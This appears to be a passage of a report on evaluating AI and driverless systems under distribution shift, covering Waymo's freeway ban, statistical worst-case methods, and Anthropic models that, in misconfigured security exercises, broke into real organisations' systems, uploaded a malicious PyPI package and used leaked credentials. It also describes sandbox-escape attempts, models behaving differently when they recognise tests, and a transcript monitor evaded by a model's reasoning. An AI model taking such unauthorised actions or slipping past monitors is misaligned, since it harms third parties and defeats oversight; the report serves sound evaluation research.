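Waymo's record also combines a good average with a serious weakness. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the company claims 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over its driverless miles. On November 5, 2026, three of its cars drove into an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the restriction applies to Waymo's permits for both deployment and driverless testing. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too, but kept operating on city streets.

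The injury-crash rate did not reflect the problem, partly because it measures a different loss. The Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions, so it adds nothing to an injury average, however much weight an evaluator gives to closures. Changing the set of distributions cannot fix this, because the loss function does not count the failure.

Closures are also rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one mile in 10,000 runs through a freeway closure, and that the cars' injury rate there is 100 times their rate elsewhere. This would raise their overall rate by only 1%, and an 82% reduction would become 81.8%. Scoring the cars by their worst case over types of road situation would have revealed the weakness if the types included closures and the loss counted incursions.

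By November, an evaluator had good reason to include closures in the set. Waymo had paused freeway rides in May over construction zones, and in June it filed a recall report describing more than a dozen incursions into closed work zones. In *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, Paoletto (2026) quotes the DMV's explanation that incursions kept recurring despite corrective actions. The harder problem was therefore showing that a known danger was gone. To show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 independent encounters without an incursion. If it changed the software partway through, it would have to argue that the earlier encounters still counted.

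The incidents don't show that Waymo's cars handle closures worse than people do. Lin and colleagues stress that a count of failures means little without the number of opportunities to fail. A fair comparison would also require the number of closures the cars passed safely, and the numbers of failures and safe passes for human drivers.

### Tests that a model recognises, or thinks it does

If a model behaves differently when it believes it is being tested, the frequency of that belief is one of the things that shifts at release. Suppose a model takes 90% of test cases for tests and misbehaves in 1% of them, and takes the other 10% for real use and misbehaves in 5% of those. Its average misbehaviour rate on the test is 1.4%. If it takes every case after release for real use, the rate rises to 5%. An evaluator can account for this shift by including distributions in which the cases it takes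 for real use are ten times as likely as in the test. But if the model recognises every test case as a test, its test average is 1%, and no reweighting can recover the 5% rate because the test contains no cases that the model takes for real use.

In 2026 Anthropic had the opposite problem, when its models mistook the real world for a test. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports on a review of 141,006 test runs. In the exercises, Claude was told to find a hidden piece of information on another machine, and that it was in a simulation with no internet access. A misconfiguration had left internet access open, and three models broke into the real systems of three organisations. A later search found the January incident. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public library from which most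 Python users install software, and then used a security company's leaked credentials to get into the company's database.

Anthropic at first considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because the models kept stating that everything was simulated. It withdrew that interpretation in September. When fresh copies of Mythos 5 were shown the same evidence piece by piece without the earlier context, they were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had read the evidence in a biased way that let it continue. An evaluator therefore can't rely on a model's own statements to tell whether it has recognised a test.

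Belief in a simulation wasn't the only variable that mattered. Claude Opus 4.7 knew that it was attacking a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Anthropic reran the model from points in the original transcript after inserting different clues:

| Clue added | Reruns in which the model acted against the real site |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Registration record of a long-established business | 67% |
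| Banner on the site saying that access is not permitted | 23% |
| Note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

This model's behaviour depended on whether it seemed to have permission, so a set of distributions that varied only how realistic the target looked would have missed the relevant variable.

Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested its models on a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the exercise's limits. It has since added such tests. The table gives the share of runs in which each of four Anthropic models misbehaved in three new scenarios. The right-hand columns were calculated for this report on the assumption that the scenarios are equally common and equally serious.

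| Model | Severe harm in a security exercise | Attempt to escape a sandbox | Attack on a simulated Hugging Face | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% | 47% | 82% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | 0% | 13% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% | 15% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% | 11% | 33% |

Mythos 5.1 has the best average score, and Sonnet 5 has the best worst-case score. Mythos 5 is last on both, and that result is more reliable than the order of the other three. Anthropic warns against using these tests to rank models precisely, because the results depend on details of the automated auditor that runs them.

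The percentages also aren't forecasts of behaviour in use, because the auditor tries to provoke misbehaviour and Anthropic doesn't know how often such conditions arise after release. In every run of the security exercise with severe harm, the model treated the situation as fake in some way, and it was fake. Models that recognise real systems might do less harm than these tests suggest, but the original incidents happened because models failed to recognise or respect real systems.

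### Restricting where the system operates

A developer can restrict the deployment distribution instead of predicting it, by limiting the system to an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which it is meant to work. In 2018, California gave Waymo its first permit for driverless testing, which covered city streets, rural roads and highways with speed limits of up to 65 mph, by day and night, according to Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018). The 2026 freeway ban narrows that domain.

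The accounting firm could pass all tax questions to a human. If drafting can still double its share of the remaining requests, A's worst case is 2.6% and B's is 3.0%, so A now has both the better average and the better worst case. But a human would have to answer 5% of requests, or 30% in a busy tax season.

Restricting a system to a domain protects against new cases and surges only if the system can tell when it has left the domain and the boundary holds in practice. A closure can appear on a freeway that was open an hour earlier. In explaining its proposed rules for automated vehicles, the California DMV (2025) notes that police or road authorities may have to direct heavy-duty vehicles onto temporary routes outside their normal ones. The cybersecurity tests were also restricted to a domain, a simulation without internet access, but nobody had checked that the boundary held. The restriction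 also doesn't protect against conditional shift inside the domain, such as a change in the law on a kind of request that the system still accepts.

A clearly stated domain may still help an agent that follows instructions. None of the original prompts told Claude which systems were in scope, and Anthropic thinks Claude probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if it had been told. The operator's note stopped Opus 4.7 completely, which supports this. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access.

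### Choosing α, or showing every α

Li and colleagues suggest setting the subpopulation fraction α to the share of the smallest group the evaluator wants to protect, which is how they chose 5% for the warfarin patients. This gives a reason for the number that patients or regulators can discuss, which a KL radius lacks. But the reason is moral, and such a group is not thereby likely to ever make up the whole deployment population, so the score is a poor forecast of overall loss.

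An evaluator can report the smallest α at which the worst-case loss is acceptable. This requires choosing an acceptable loss instead of an α, and that choice may be easier to defend. An evaluator can also publish the worst-case loss at every α. The curves for the accounting models cross at α = 80%, where shares can grow by up to a quarter.

Publishing the curve prevents a developer from picking a flattering α, but the developer still chooses the attributes. With tax questions grouped under "questions", A's curve stays below B's until shares can double, so the whole curve is flattering. Having someone other than the seller choose the attributes before seeing any scores is a better protection. Mukundan and colleagues recommend an independently reviewed "Validity Case", a document that ties each claim about a system to its evidence, its assumptions and the uses it permits. Reviewers could ask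 why tax questions and look-ups are in one group.

### Setting the radius from past shifts

Records of earlier deployments can be used to relate the radius to a probability. Suppose the firm has measured how far the traffic moved from the test mix in each of 19 past releases. If the next release is like the others, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the largest shift, so the next one has a 5% chance of exceeding all 19 past shifts. The largest past shift is therefore a radius with a 95% chance of being wide enough. This calculation works for any measure of distance, so KL divergence's lack of a natural unit matters less.

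The method's weak point is its assumption that the next release will resemble past ones. That assumption fails when the system gains a connector to a new service, an attacker appears or the product is redesigned. The method also needs labelled data from past releases for the radius to cover conditional shift.

Even a well-calibrated radius can give a needlessly pessimistic score. Jin and colleagues built worst-case intervals for the replicated experiments, using data from those experiments to choose the KL radius. The intervals contained the actual results as often as intended, but they were much wider than intervals from a method that treated the shifts as random.

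### Shifts as accidents

That method comes from a different picture of how distributions change. Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts*, consider changes that result from many small, unrelated causes. They divide the possible cases into $m$ pieces of equal probability and multiply each piece's probability by a random positive weight $W_j$, rescaled so that the total is still 1. When $m$ is large, the expected loss after the shift is approximately

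$$R_Q \approx R_P + \delta\,\mathrm{sd}_P(\ell)\,Z, \qquad \delta = \frac{\mathrm{sd}(W)}{\mathbb{E}[W]\sqrt{m}}$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable and $\mathrm{sd}_P(\ell)$ is the standard deviation of the loss on individual cases. The factor $\sqrt m$ appears because some pieces become more common and others rarer, and most of the effects cancel.

There is no such cancellation in the worst case, because the worst distribution makes exactly the failed cases more common. Suppose there are 400 pieces, and the weights have a standard deviation of half their mean, so $\delta = 0.025$. Model A's failure rate after a random shift then has a 95% range of 1.9% to 3.5%. The χ² ball just large enough to contain a typical random shift has a radius of 0.25, and A's worst-case failure rate over that ball is 10.8%. The worst-case increase is $\sqrt{400} = 20$ times the standard deviation of the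 random change.

The random model also includes conditional shift, where the failure rate changes within a group. Reweighting the kinds of request leaves this out. The failure rate within a group typically changes by $\delta$ times the standard deviation of the loss in that group, divided by the square root of the group's share. Failure rates are therefore least predictable in small groups with uncertain outcomes. For A, the typical change is 0.3 points on look-ups and 4.5 points on tax questions.

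Because one value of $\delta$ applies to every feature of the cases, an evaluator can estimate it from unlabelled data. Jin and colleagues measure how far the average of each of $L$ observed features has moved, in standard deviations:

$$t_X = \sqrt{\frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{\big(\mathbb{E}_Q[X_l]-\mathbb{E}_P[X_l]\big)^2}{\mathrm{Var}_P(X_l)}}$$

They then assume that the conditional shift, measured in the same way, is no larger than $t_X$. Under this assumption, their intervals reached the intended 95% coverage for most of the replicated experiments. If the features of the accounting firm's requests have moved by 0.1 standard deviations on average, the same assumption implies that A's failure rate is within 1.6 points of the reweighted estimate.

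The rule may work less well for AI traffic than for the experiments. The experiments assigned participants to treatments at random, and this part of the data didn't shift. Jin and colleagues explain that this fixed part helps keep the conditional shift below the covariate shift. User traffic has no such part. If everything shifts at random, the model implies that the conditional shift will exceed $t_X$ about a third of the time, so a 95% interval for A needs to be about twice as wide.

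A larger limitation is that many shifts aren't accidental. Jin and colleagues restrict their conclusions to settings like these replications, where people tried to keep conditions the same, and give a switch from recruiting students to recruiting middle-aged people as a counterexample. Tax season is similar because it moves thousands of requests in the same direction for one reason. Attackers act deliberately, and the weights can't create new cases. *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (2026) addresses part of this problem by splitting a shift into a systematic change, which the analyst adjusts for, and random disturbances around it. For the accounting assistant, the developer might adjust for the expected tax season and then add a range for random disturbances.

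The random model doesn't help the developer choose between the two accounting models, either. For right-or-wrong losses, $\mathrm{sd}_P(\ell)$ depends only on the average, so B's range has a higher upper end than A's, 3.9% against 3.5%. The random model is therefore mainly useful for putting a realistic margin of error around the average. *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference* (2022) describes such intervals as valid on average over possible shifts, which is a weaker guarantee than a bound that holds for every distribution in a set.

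### Fresh audits and monitoring

Audits of a random sample of current results, like Manoharan's for power grids, stay valid no matter how the distribution has changed. For an AI product, they would detect conditional shift, new kinds of request and the effects of users' reactions, as long as someone can tell right answers from wrong ones. They can't help with the choice before release, and a sample of ordinary size will probably miss a rare disaster.

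Automatic monitors can check every action instead of a sample, but they can share the system's mistakes. Anthropic ran one monitor, which reads transcripts after the fact, on the incident in which Mythos 5 uploaded the malicious package. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. It flagged about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning. But the internal research model broke into another outside system, and its reasoning revealed the attack, so removing the reasoning would have hidden that incident. Newer monitors that can block actions as they happen caught these behaviours reliably in Anthropic's tests.

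Stopping a failure quickly matters most when harm builds up over time. PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package in less than an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it.
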